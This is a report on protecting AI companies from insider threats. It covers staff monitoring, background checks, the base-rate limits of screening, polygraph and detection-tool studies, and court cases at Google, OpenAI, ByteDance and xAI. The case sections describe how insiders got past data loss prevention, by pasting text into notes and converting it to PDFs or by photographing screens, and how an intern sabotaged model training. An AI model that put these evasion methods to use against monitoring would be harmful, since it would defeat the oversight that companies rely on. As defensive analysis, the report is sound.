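Software on an employee's work computer records when she signs in, which files she copies, what she prints, which websites she visits and whom she emails. Door readers record when she enters and leaves the building. If she badges out at six and someone uses her account from a desk in the office at nine, an intruder may have her password, or she may have followed a colleague back in without badging in.

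Monitoring software can apply fixed rules, such as raising an alert when one username connects from two countries within an hour. It can also use anomaly detection, which compares an employee's activity with their own past behaviour or with their colleagues'. Fixed rules miss misconduct that nobody anticipated. Anomaly detection can catch new kinds of misconduct, but it also flags harmless changes in behaviour caused by new projects, deadlines or a return from leave.

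The company repeats some checks at intervals and whenever an employee's access changes significantly. RAND suggested repeating them every six months for people with sensitive access. That may be often enough to notice growing debts, but it is too slow to catch many thefts. Carnegie Mellon's CERT division, which studies insider cases, found that two-thirds of known insider scenarios develop in less than a month.

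Colleagues may notice signs that software can't, such as heavy drinking, anger about a lost promotion, or an odd interest in another team's work. They are more likely to report these signs if reports usually lead to help for the person concerned, and will probably report very little if they think of it as informing on a friend.

When an alert or a report looks serious, a few people from the security, personnel and legal departments investigate. They preserve the records, look for innocent explanations and may narrow the employee's access in the meantime. When an employee leaves, the company closes their accounts the same day and collects their devices. It also reviews what they copied before giving notice, since someone planning to take something has good reason to do it before then. These steps can't remove the algorithmic insights the employee remembers.

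### Commercial checks and government clearances

Most technology companies buy a commercial background check, which covers much less than the investigation behind a US security clearance.

| | Ordinary commercial check | US government clearance |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Usually criminal records and past employment | Also finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media |
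| Where the information comes from | Public records, former employers and the applicant | Detailed government forms, fingerprints, interviews, government files and sometimes a polygraph test |
| What happens to someone who lies | Rejection or dismissal | Possibly prosecution as well |
| Who can get one | Almost any employer, with the applicant's consent | Only people whom the government has a reason to clear |

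Gekker and colleagues argue that commercial checks can't reveal whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or has troubling contacts with a foreign intelligence service. The experts they consulted ranked government-style checks for AI staff in sensitive roles as the tenth most cost-effective step the field could take. The government could extend formal clearances to AI researchers, or it could run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Selected checks look more practical because the industry has many foreign staff, some of whom could not get a clearance.

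A clearance investigation collects more information, but that doesn't show how much better it predicts who will betray an employer, and Gekker and colleagues give no figures on this. Their case is strongest for facts that only a government is likely to hold, such as an applicant's past meetings with a known intelligence officer.

The law prevents private employers from copying the whole process. In the United States, employers need an applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and they can't ask about disabilities before offering the job. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, with exceptions for some security and pharmaceutical firms and for investigations of specific losses. Discrimination law limits how employers can use information about nationality, so questions about foreign ties have to concern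 actual obligations and conduct. In the EU, private employers can process criminal records only where the law specifically allows it.

Screening also has practical limits. A company can't search intelligence files, and it may be unable to confirm a court record or a former job in another country. A credit report may show an applicant's debts, but not secret payments from a foreign government.

### Five threats among 5,000 staff

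Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when threats are rare. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, five of whom are threats, and uses a screen that catches 80 per cent of threats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. The screen flags four of the five threats and about 250 of the 4,995 harmless people. A person on that list of 254 has about a 1.6 per cent chance of being a threat.

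This happens because of the base rate, the share of the screened group who really are threats. If b is the base rate, s the share of threats the screen catches, and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a threat is:

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The table applies the same screen to groups with different base rates.

| Base rate | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
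|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% |

A flag that is weak evidence against a randomly chosen employee can therefore be strong evidence against one of two suspects. For at least half the flags in the 5,000-person company to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag at most four harmless staff (0.08 per cent), instead of 250.

The company could give the 254 flagged people a second, independent screen of the same quality. This would leave about three threats and 12 harmless people, a short enough list to investigate properly, but the two screens together would miss about two of the five threats. If the company instead gave all staff both screens and investigated everyone who failed either one, it would catch nearly all five threats, along with about 487 harmless people.

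Real screens are rarely independent. Someone who works odd hours and often travels abroad to see family might be flagged by two screens for the same innocent reasons. If half of the 250 harmless people had a trait that always set off both screens, the second would still flag about 131 of them. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found good theoretical reasons for combining screens, but no serious studies of how well this works.

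If the company screened only the 50 people who can reach the weights, and the base rate among them was the same, it would expect two or three false alarms. Each flag would still have a more than 98 per cent chance of being wrong, but the company could investigate two or three people carefully. These 50 people could also do the most harm. Keeping this group small is another reason to limit access to the weights.

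Nobody knows the base rate of spies at an AI company. The National Research Council pointed out that the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents it had ever employed. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the rate would be one in 10,000, and only one in 600 people flagged by the screen in the example would be a spy. Careless disclosure, including what the council called "pillow talk", is probably far more common than spying, so the people flagged by a check for it would be correctly flagged more often than those flagged by an equally accurate check for spies.

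### What the polygraph research found

A polygraph measures heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses them to judge whether the person is lying. Few AI companies could lawfully use one to screen staff. The council's review is still useful to them because it is an unusually thorough study of a screening tool, and its reasoning about base rates applies to any tool of similar accuracy.

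The council's committee based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies, all of them about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. A participant might "steal" something and then deny it, so both the participant and the examiner knew exactly what the questions were about. In employee screening, the examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. The committee found only one field study directly relevant to screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The committee concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents were much better than chance but far from perfect, and that screening tests were almost certainly less accurate.

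The committee imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy of 0.90, which roughly means that a randomly chosen spy would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90 per cent of the time. The committee thought real polygraphs were less accurate than this.

| How the examiners set the test | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged |
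|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

These figures are calculated for a hypothetical agency. Both rows assume an equally accurate test and differ only in how suspicious a response has to be before the examiners count it as a failure. In medicine, a doctor can follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one. The committee knew of no such follow-up for the polygraph, so only a detailed investigation could separate the eight spies from the 1,598 loyal employees who also failed.

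Some agencies seemed to prefer few false alarms. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph tests, in which 290 people, or 3 per cent, gave significant responses or useful information. The committee inferred that most people who posed a serious threat would pass such a test. The CIA had the opposite problem. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years.

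Officials in several agencies told the committee that they considered anyone who passed a polygraph test to be cleared of suspicion. The committee considered this dangerous because it could lead an agency to relax its other precautions. People can also learn to control the responses a polygraph measures. Liars have passed by doing this in some laboratory experiments, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably train its agents to do the same.

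The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in employee screening. The policy question remained open, and the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed narrowing, expanding and abolishing the department's screening programme among the options for Congress.

### Finding planted insiders in real monitoring data

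Researchers have few known insiders on whom to test monitoring software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, partly solved this problem with a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales, or ADAMS. It obtained real records of computer use by about 5,500 people at an unnamed organisation, who each generated about 1,000 recorded events a day. Every month, a red team led by CERT added invented misconduct to some of these people's records. The researchers building the detection software learned which records the red team had altered only after the software had produced its scores.

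In 2013, Senator, Goldberg and colleagues reported the results for the first two months in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. Their system, PRODIGAL, scored each person's activity on each day (a "user-day"). In the main planted scenario, three employees conspired to steal company intellectual property and start a rival company. The best result was 0.979 on a scale like the polygraph committee's, meaning the software nearly always rated a planted user-day as more suspicious than an ordinary one. But the researchers ran 484 experiments with many methods, and some did worse than guessing. They said the system was not yet ready for deployment.

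In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues later extended the tests to 16 months of data and 54 planted cases. The best method changed from month to month, so they combined the scores of several. The combined score ranged from about 0.75 to 0.93, depending on the month. It usually beat software designed to catch one type of offender, such as a saboteur or a thief of intellectual property, even when the planted case matched that type. This is encouraging for a company that can't predict what a thief will do.

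A method that scores high on this scale can still produce many false leads to check. The combined method averaged 0.87 across the individual cases that the researchers compared, so about 13 per cent of ordinary user-days looked more suspicious than a typical planted one. In a month with 150,000 user-days, nearly 20,000 ordinary ones would rank above the planted one.

Investigators don't need to find every suspicious day, however, because one good lead may be enough to uncover a whole plot. In two versions of the conspiracy, the most suspicious planted user-day ranked 13th and 17th out of about 150,000, although the planted events made up only about half a per cent of the conspirators' activity. An analyst checking a short list could have found both. But these ranks came from the method that performed best that month, and a company would not know in advance which method that would be.

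Goldberg and colleagues could not measure the rate of false alarms, because nobody knew whether any of the 5,500 real people were insiders. The red team also based its plots on past cases and its own experience, so the tests may not represent the methods of people who were never caught. A version of PRODIGAL intended for everyday use scored staff once a week, which might help investigators after a theft but would be too slow to stop someone from copying a file in an afternoon.

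### Trials at three companies

Detection software has more trouble in ordinary companies, where records are incomplete and analysts must handle every alert. *Insider-threat detection* (Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2022) describes trials, in three multinational companies, of a tool developed at Oxford University.

| Company | People monitored | Alerts per day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, IT services | 4,330 | About 360 | No alert led to an insider |
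| B, energy | 19,786 | 3,713 | The tool found one of eight staged insiders |
| C, energy | 33,542 | 2,350 | The company did not let its analysts give feedback on individual alerts |

Company B's tool found only one of the eight kinds of insider attack that employees acted out, but it had no fair chance of finding the other seven. Their records were either missing or mixed into the data that the tool used to learn normal behaviour. The staged insider it found was the only person to set off more than two high-severity alerts in a day, and one success is too few to estimate a detection rate.

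The number of alerts is better evidence. If each alert took an analyst five minutes, company B would need 39 full-time analysts to keep up. The researchers had deliberately switched on many kinds of alert. When they kept only those designed for the staged attacks, the number fell to 378 a day, or about four analysts' work. But they could choose those alerts because they knew which attacks to expect.

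At company A, ten people had each decrypted more than 10,000 files in a day. The company's analysts were surprised to have missed this. They found that one person had been copying files between hard drives for legitimate reasons, and that none of the ten had handled sensitive files. The tool couldn't check whether files were sensitive because it had no list of sensitive files. An AI company's weights are easier to monitor because they are a few very large files on known servers. An unusual copy of one of those files is a much stronger sign of a threat than an unusual day of ordinary office work.

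Erola and colleagues also found that real employees behaved more erratically than the simulated employees in earlier tests, so the tool raised many more serious alerts. Some records identified a computer but not the person using it. None of the companies could supply a usable list of people's jobs, so the tool could not compare an engineer with other engineers. Tests on artificial data are therefore likely to overstate how well such tools work.

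### Language models as detectors

Newer systems use language models, which can read emails, chat messages and login records together and might recognise an innocent explanation that older software would miss. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one used at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The system asks several models whether a record looks malicious and gives more weight to those that did well on similar tasks. The paper reports that the system cut manual review of security records by about 90 per cent.

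That figure measures how much work the system saves, not how many insiders it catches. A company could save as much work by discarding nine in ten records at random. In Li and colleagues' accuracy tests, RedChronos matched or beat earlier methods, but the tests used the CERT datasets, which are artificial records of invented employees.

The CERT data may be too easy a test. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) reports that existing methods average 0.99 on it but only 0.83 on a newer artificial dataset. The score combines the share of threats found with the share of flags that are correct, and 1.0 is perfect. The newer dataset comes from *Chimera* (2025), in which AI agents played the staff of technology, financial and medical organisations for a simulated month and carried out 15 kinds of insider attack.

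Flynt also built an artificial company and tested ten language models on 51 days of its records. Eight of the models scored the same at picking out people who deserved a closer look, but some of them then made more mistakes than others in deciding who was guilty. In one attack, a malicious insider tricked a colleague by telephone and then logged in to the colleague's account. The stronger models classified the colleague as a victim, while the weaker ones detected the attack but classified the colleague as the culprit. Models whose final verdicts were equally accurate differed by a factor of about 100 in their rate of false alarms at the first stage, so a company that compared them only on final verdicts could end up with far more alerts than it could handle.

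Flynt's test had only three insiders: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. Planted misconduct made up nearly 4 per cent of its records. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used artificial computer logs in which 1 per cent of the messages came from insider activity. Only about 0.08 per cent of user-days in the early PRODIGAL tests contained planted activity, and the real share in most companies is probably lower. Flags are more often correct when threats are common, so tests with a high share of planted threats can make a detector look more useful than it would be in a real workplace.

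Investigators also need to know why a model flagged someone, or they may waste time on the wrong evidence. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines this problem with small models, mostly on the CERT data. Some of its findings did not hold when the researchers retrained the same model from a different random starting point.

Language models have improved a great deal since early 2026, and the newest would probably do better on all these tests. But researchers would still need records of real insider threats, or at least of ones staged in real companies, to measure how many a model catches and how many innocent people it flags.

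### The case for screening anyway

Defenders of screening can accept these results and still argue that it is worthwhile, because catching spies among existing staff is only one of its purposes. It may also deter people, keep out applicants with false identities, and help a company decide whom to look at more closely.

Screening may deter theft, but this effect is hard to measure. Someone who wants to steal weights may not apply to a company that screens carefully, and a tempted employee may decide that the risk of discovery is too high. Deterring a would-be thief would be as useful as catching one and would add no false alarms. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect and led some people to confess. It based this on agency reports and indirect evidence, and noted a striking lack of scientific evidence about what makes deterrence work.

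Even an inaccurate screening test can deter people who believe it works. But employees may stop trusting it if they read the research on its accuracy, and managers who do trust it may neglect other protections. The test probably deters opportunists most easily, because they have careers to lose. A trained agent with a foreign state's support has less to fear. Strict screening may also put off honest applicants. A company can't count how many honest or dishonest people it has deterred from applying, because they leave no record.

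Identity checks have a better logical basis than most screening because a company can establish now whether an applicant is the person named on a passport, whereas it can only predict future loyalty. False alarms are also usually easy to resolve, since an honest applicant whose documents don't match can provide another document or visit the office. Gekker and colleagues show that ordinary checks sometimes fail, citing North Korean workers who got American IT jobs with stolen identities, but they give no figure for how many such people a stricter check would stop.

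The best measurements support using screening to decide who needs closer review. In the 5,000-person example, one in 1,000 staff is a threat, compared with about one in 64 of those flagged by one screen. PRODIGAL, using real records, similarly ranked planted conspirators near the top of a very long list. Screening is useful in this way only if the company treats a flag as a reason to look further. Dismissing all 254 flagged people would remove four threats and about 250 loyal staff. The council advised agencies never to act against an employee because of a polygraph result alone.

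How strict screening should be also depends on whom the company screens and when. The council noted that false alarms usually do less harm before hiring, when the applicant has no inside knowledge or specialised training for the job. They do more harm when the applicant is hard to replace, as a nuclear physicist is compared with an airport baggage screener. Leading AI researchers are closer to the physicist. A company might therefore set a strict standard for proof of identity, which honest people can meet, but be slower to reject applicants based on judgements about their character.

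Whatever standard a company chooses, screening will miss some threats. The council favoured security measures that make spying harder without anyone having to identify the spy. In the example with two screens, about two of the five threats would still be working at the company, and the damage they could do would depend on whether either could copy the weights alone.

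## What court cases show about insiders

Researchers who test detection software have to make up most of the insiders they test it on, but court records describe real ones. These records often include details that companies would otherwise keep private, such as what an employee could open, what they copied and how the employer found out. Five cases, at Google, OpenAI, ByteDance and xAI, are especially relevant to AI developers. A jury has convicted one of the accused, Linwei Ding. Prosecutors or former employers have accused the others, who may have good answers.

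### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019, and he helped develop the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about the machines and the AI models they ran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He copied technical documents, not model weights. The department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists among them designs for Google's own AI chips, a networking card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training large models.

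He first uploaded files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. According to The Wire China's detailed coverage of the trial, he moved 129 files that day and had moved nearly 600 documents by July. Also that May, he had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing start-up, which in June offered him a job as chief technology officer. The first charges, in March 2024, mentioned more than 500 files. Prosecutors later put the total at over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages, and counted 105 trade secrets among them.

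Google had data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential files leaving the network. Prosecutors said Ding evaded it by copying material from Google's documents into the notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Software that can detect a protected file may still miss text copied from it into a new file.

In early December 2023, Google's security staff found that Ding had uploaded 66 files. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was planning to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said that he had no other job and wasn't looking for one, although he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing two weeks earlier. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

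On 29 December, Google received a tip about what he had been doing in Beijing. Investigators searched his laptop logs and found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched the code names of Google's most advanced AI chips. The first upload was about 19 months old. Google's systems had recorded the evidence, but apparently nobody had searched it thoroughly, even when an investigator already had a reason to question him.

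Prosecutors said that in December 2023 a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance, which made it look as if he was at work in the United States. Comparing the badge record with where his laptop was connecting from might have exposed this.

A check before hiring would probably have found nothing. Ding had a master's degree from an American university and had worked for two established American chip companies. He began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, more than a year after he joined Google. If Google had repeated its checks every six months, as RAND suggests for people with sensitive access, it would have had about three chances to ask about outside work before the first upload. But he lied when the investigator asked him directly, so asking might not have helped on its own.

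He also deceived the investment firm that backed his company. When it asked for references, prosecutors said, he gave it an email address he had created in the name of a Google vice-president. When the firm asked for a call, he downloaded a program that disguises the user's voice. It is unclear whether the call took place, but he got the money. An employer runs the same risk if it relies on the contact details an applicant provides for a referee.

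In January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, leaving the theft convictions in place. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a sentence of one year minus one day and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

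How much harm Ding did is uncertain. His lawyers said that the files were notes to help him remember his work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone or opened them after uploading them. In the ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This makes the 19 months more worrying, because a more careful thief could have lasted longer. Ding used his own name and work laptop, and publicly advertised his connection with Google.

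### Three relatives and the secrets of phone chips

In a second Google case, prosecutors accuse Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor Ghandali of stealing trade secrets from Google and from the company that makes Snapdragon phone chips. The *Indictment* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 18 February, charges them with conspiracy and theft, and includes a count of obstruction. The Google documents concerned the security of the Pixel phone processor, including its cryptography and Google's analysis of how someone might attack it. They were not about frontier AI models, but the methods of copying would work just as well on AI research.

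Samaneh Ghandali became a full-time hardware engineer at Google in 2019 and moved to a chip security job there in April 2021. Prosecutors say that from August 2021 to July 2023 she sent more than 300 files to a messaging app based outside the United States. Her sister, an intern at Google from March to June 2022, allegedly sent more than 35. Her husband, Khosravi, applied to Google more than 40 times and was never hired, but prosecutors say Google files were on the laptop he used for work at the other chip company. Google never gave him access to its documents, but he could get them through his wife.

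Google's security systems caught part of this early. In June 2022 they detected that Soroor Ghandali had copied files to a USB drive. She signed an affidavit saying she had deleted everything and sent nothing to anyone outside the company. Prosecutors say she had also been using the messaging app, and that her sister Samaneh went on using it for another 13 months. In July 2023 the systems detected Samaneh's uploads to the app. Google interviewed her, cut off her access and dismissed her in September.

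She too signed an affidavit, admitting the uploads but saying she had shared the files with nobody. That same day, according to the indictment, someone used a laptop associated with the couple to look up how to delete the app's history and how long a phone company keeps messages.

The alleged copying then shifted to photographing screens, which file-monitoring software can't detect. Between August 2023 and March 2024, someone used Samaneh Ghandali's phone to photograph Khosravi's computer screens while they showed his employer's confidential material. About 24 of the photographs were taken the night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, and prosecutors say that someone opened at least 19 of the couple's screen photographs in Iran. The FBI later found more than 800 photographs of screens on one laptop. A company can ban phones from a room where people read its most sensitive research,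 but it can't enforce the ban in employees' homes.

The rest of the case shows the limits of a commercial background check. The FBI searched the family's home in March 2024. In May, Samaneh Ghandali started work as a security research engineer at another large chip company, where she stayed for about 11 months. Khosravi kept his job until August 2025. A criminal records search in those years would have found no charges, because prosecutors brought none until 2026. Former employers are also often reluctant to tell a new employer why someone left.

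The case also illustrates how links between colleagues weaken two-person control. Samaneh Ghandali recommended her husband and her sister to Google several times each. If the allegations are true, two of the people with access at Google were working together. Asking staff about close relatives at the company or its competitors is an ordinary conflict-of-interest question, and the company could use the answers to identify pairs of people who should not approve each other's work.

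### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company concluded that the device had been there for about two days. On 9 October, police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025. He faces one charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations with a device, which carries up to five years in prison.

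Alfozan had no authority to use the room, which only executives and their assistants could book. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an AI assistant inside the company which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the offices recorded him near it on ten days in September.

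Each of these signs is ordinary by itself, though together they look suspicious in hindsight. Engineers look up meeting rooms and walk past them every day, so an alarm for either would mostly flag harmless people, the same base-rate problem that limits other screens. The records became more useful after staff found the device, because investigators could then look for one person who matched several of them. OpenAI put a camera in the room, and on 5 October it recorded Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a second recording board in a bag he had left in a printer room.

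It is unclear what Alfozan obtained, if anything. Nobody could recover or decrypt the files on the device's memory card. OpenAI told the press that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors have since said that investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also said that investigators found AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content. If that is right, the recording probably began well before 28 September.

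The two sides also disagree about whom he was working for. Prosecutors say he was in regular contact with Saudi officials and a member of the royal family. They also say, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets his wife and infant son used to leave the country in October. His lawyer replied in a motion, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent.

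No court has convicted the former OpenAI engineer of a crime. On 24 November a judge granted him release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence that he spied for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December.

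The exchange that Focal News quotes most fully took place in May 2026, ten months after OpenAI hired Alfozan. In it, a royal contact told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Vetting before he joined couldn't have found this exchange. A rule requiring staff to report contacts with foreign officials might have alerted the company to it. RAND's researchers propose this rule at the fourth of their levels for protecting research. But such contacts are often innocent, and a spy presumably wouldn't report them.

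In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report that researchers think the case shows a need for tighter controls on what employees can access. That is reasonable, but the room was already off limits to Alfozan. If the charge is true, the rule failed because nothing physically enforced it. A lock that opened only for certain badges, or regular searches for hidden devices, would have addressed this more directly than another written rule.

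### Accusations by ByteDance and xAI

The ByteDance case is the only one of the five about sabotage. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with the training of a model in a research project. According to online rumours, the interference affected 8,000 chips and caused tens of millions of dollars in damage. ByteDance said those figures were seriously exaggerated and that its commercial products and large models were unharmed. It then sued the intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

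ByteDance's public statement did not explain how the company traced the interference or how long it had gone on. Such sabotage may be hard to recognise, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and engineers look for a bug first. A record of who changed which code or file, and when, would help them distinguish sabotage from a bug. The case also shows that an intern can be in a position to do damage. It makes more sense to base checks on what a person can alter than to check interns lightly because they stay only a few months.

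In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer in federal court in California. The company alleged that in July, shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, he copied confidential files about its Grok models from his work laptop to a personal system. xAI said it discovered the copying in August when it reviewed logs from its security software, and that the engineer then admitted taking files and trying to hide it. In September, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI. The order was meant to protect xAI while the case continued and was not a verdict.

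If xAI's account is accurate, its monitoring detected copying much faster than Google's did in Ding's case, but still too late to prevent it. A company that reviews a departing employee's recent copying on the day they resign could shorten the delay to hours and might catch them before they start work for a competitor.

### How the cases came to light

| Case | Legal position | What the person took or damaged | Time before discovery | What exposed it |
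|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing | Designs and software for AI data centres | About 19 months | A tip, after Google had closed a first inquiry |
| The Ghandalis and Khosravi, Google and a chip company | Indicted in February 2026 | Security designs for phone chips | Almost two years for Samaneh Ghandali's uploads | Google's security systems |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged in October 2026 | Possibly conversations in an executive conference room | About two days for the device, perhaps longer overall | Staff found the device |
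| Intern, ByteDance | Dismissed, then sued | A model's training | Not public | Not public |
| Engineer, xAI | Sued in August 2025 | Files about Grok | Weeks | A review of security logs |

Most of these cases concern documents and know-how, and none is mainly about stolen model weights. That fits RAND's view that research secrets are harder to guard, but the pattern has other possible explanations. Engineers who want a better job or a company of their own have more use for designs they can build on than for a finished model they would have to hide. People may also have stolen weights without being caught.

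Defences designed for weights would have done little against the copying at Google. If each of Ding's 14,000 pages took up a megabyte, which is generous for text, they would total 14 gigabytes. Spread over the year in which he did most of the uploading, that is about 1.2 gigabytes a month, slightly more than the one gigabyte a month that RAND gave as an example of a limit for researchers who work with weights. A one-terabyte model is about 70 times as large as the whole collection. To protect documents, a company has to look at what leaves and where it goes, because the amount may not stand out.

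Another gap is the knowledge that employees take with them when they leave. In August 2022, the chairman of the Beijing start-up asked Ding whether Google's internal library was subject to confidentiality rules. Ding messaged back that the documents were, "but knowledge is not", once someone has left the job. He was partly right, since the law generally lets people use their skills and experience at a new company, though not their old employer's trade secrets.

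The timing of the cases supports continued monitoring over a single check at hiring. Ding began copying files three years after he joined Google, and Samaneh Ghandali allegedly began about two years after she became a full-time employee. Alfozan allegedly asked questions about meeting rooms roughly 13 months into his job. None of the five companies has accused these people of using a false identity, although Anthropic has reported on applicants who did.

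Soroor Ghandali is an exception, because she allegedly sent out files within about a month of starting her internship. Even in her case, it is not obvious what an earlier check would have found. The tiered access that Gekker and colleagues recommend would have been a better precaution.

But monitoring did not do especially well in these cases. It recorded Ding's uploads without anyone noticing them for most of the 19 months, and it took almost two years to stop Samaneh Ghandali. In the two Google cases, staff also made the mistake of relying on signed assurances, which they obtained three times after finding an employee or intern moving files. Ding still had thousands of pages that the investigator didn't know about, and prosecutors say both sisters' statements were false. An affidavit may help in a later lawsuit, but it is poor evidence that the files are gone. Before closing an inquiry,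 investigators should search the person's full upload history, including services other than the one that set off the alarm. Such a search would probably have exposed Ding three weeks before the tip did. It would probably also have exposed Soroor Ghandali's alleged use of the messaging app in 2022.

Ding's case also supports making it easy to report concerns. Automated monitoring had found 66 of his files, but the investigator drew the wrong conclusion from them. Google got the fact it needed to interpret the files from a person who knew what Ding was doing in Beijing.

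### Cases that never reach a court

Five cases can't show how common insider theft is, because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Companies may also dismiss someone quietly to avoid publicity. Google's first inquiry into Ding would have stayed private without the tip, and the public learned about Soroor Ghandali's USB drive only because of a later indictment.

The known cases probably also overrepresent careless thieves. Suppose ten careless insiders and ten careful ones steal from AI companies, and the companies catch half of the careless ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones. On average, they would catch five careless thieves and 0.5 careful ones, so about 91 per cent of the known thieves would be careless, compared with half of all thieves. These rates are invented, but any large difference in the chance of being caught would have a similar effect. Advice based on court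 cases is therefore better at stopping people like Ding than a trained agent who photographs a screen once a week.

Prosecutors' priorities also affect the sample. The Wire China notes that the US government ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. The government still wanted to bring cases like Ding's. Foreign ties are prominent in the three criminal cases partly because national security officials consider such cases more important. An American engineer who takes files to an American competitor is more likely to face a civil suit, or no legal action. The defendants' nationalities therefore don't show which employees a company should distrust.

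## What companies disclose and what governments require

AI companies describe their security in safety policies, progress reports, stock-market filings and replies to journalists. Outsiders can rarely verify these statements, so most of them show only that a company claims to have a measure or plans to introduce one. Admissions of failure and descriptions of current controls are more credible than goals for next year, because a company has little reason to invent a failure and its staff could contradict a false account of its controls.

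### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's main document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 and revised many times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons such as biological ones. One half of ASL-3 covers misuse by customers, and the other, the security standard, covers theft of the model's weights.

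Anthropic's security standard was meant to stop theft by activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states using widely known methods. It did not cover states that specifically targeted Anthropic, or about ten other groups with comparable resources.

The standard included red-teaming. Anthropic said it expected to bring in independent experts, well known in the industry and successful in hacking competitions, to test its defences periodically and broadly. It also expected 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related work. But the policy set no pass mark for these tests. It called only for plans to audit the defences and report the findings to management, so the company would not have breached the policy if a red team had reached the weights.

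On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still displays a more detailed plan from October 2024, which it describes as non-binding. The plan includes several levels of staff clearance, a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks, and approval by more than one person for temporary access to the weights. Outside red teams would play disloyal insiders and compromised suppliers. The company would also plant fake weights as traps, search its premises for hidden surveillance devices, and test its physical security by trying to get past it. Anthropic said that many of these measures were already in place, but did not say which ones.

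### The insiders it left out

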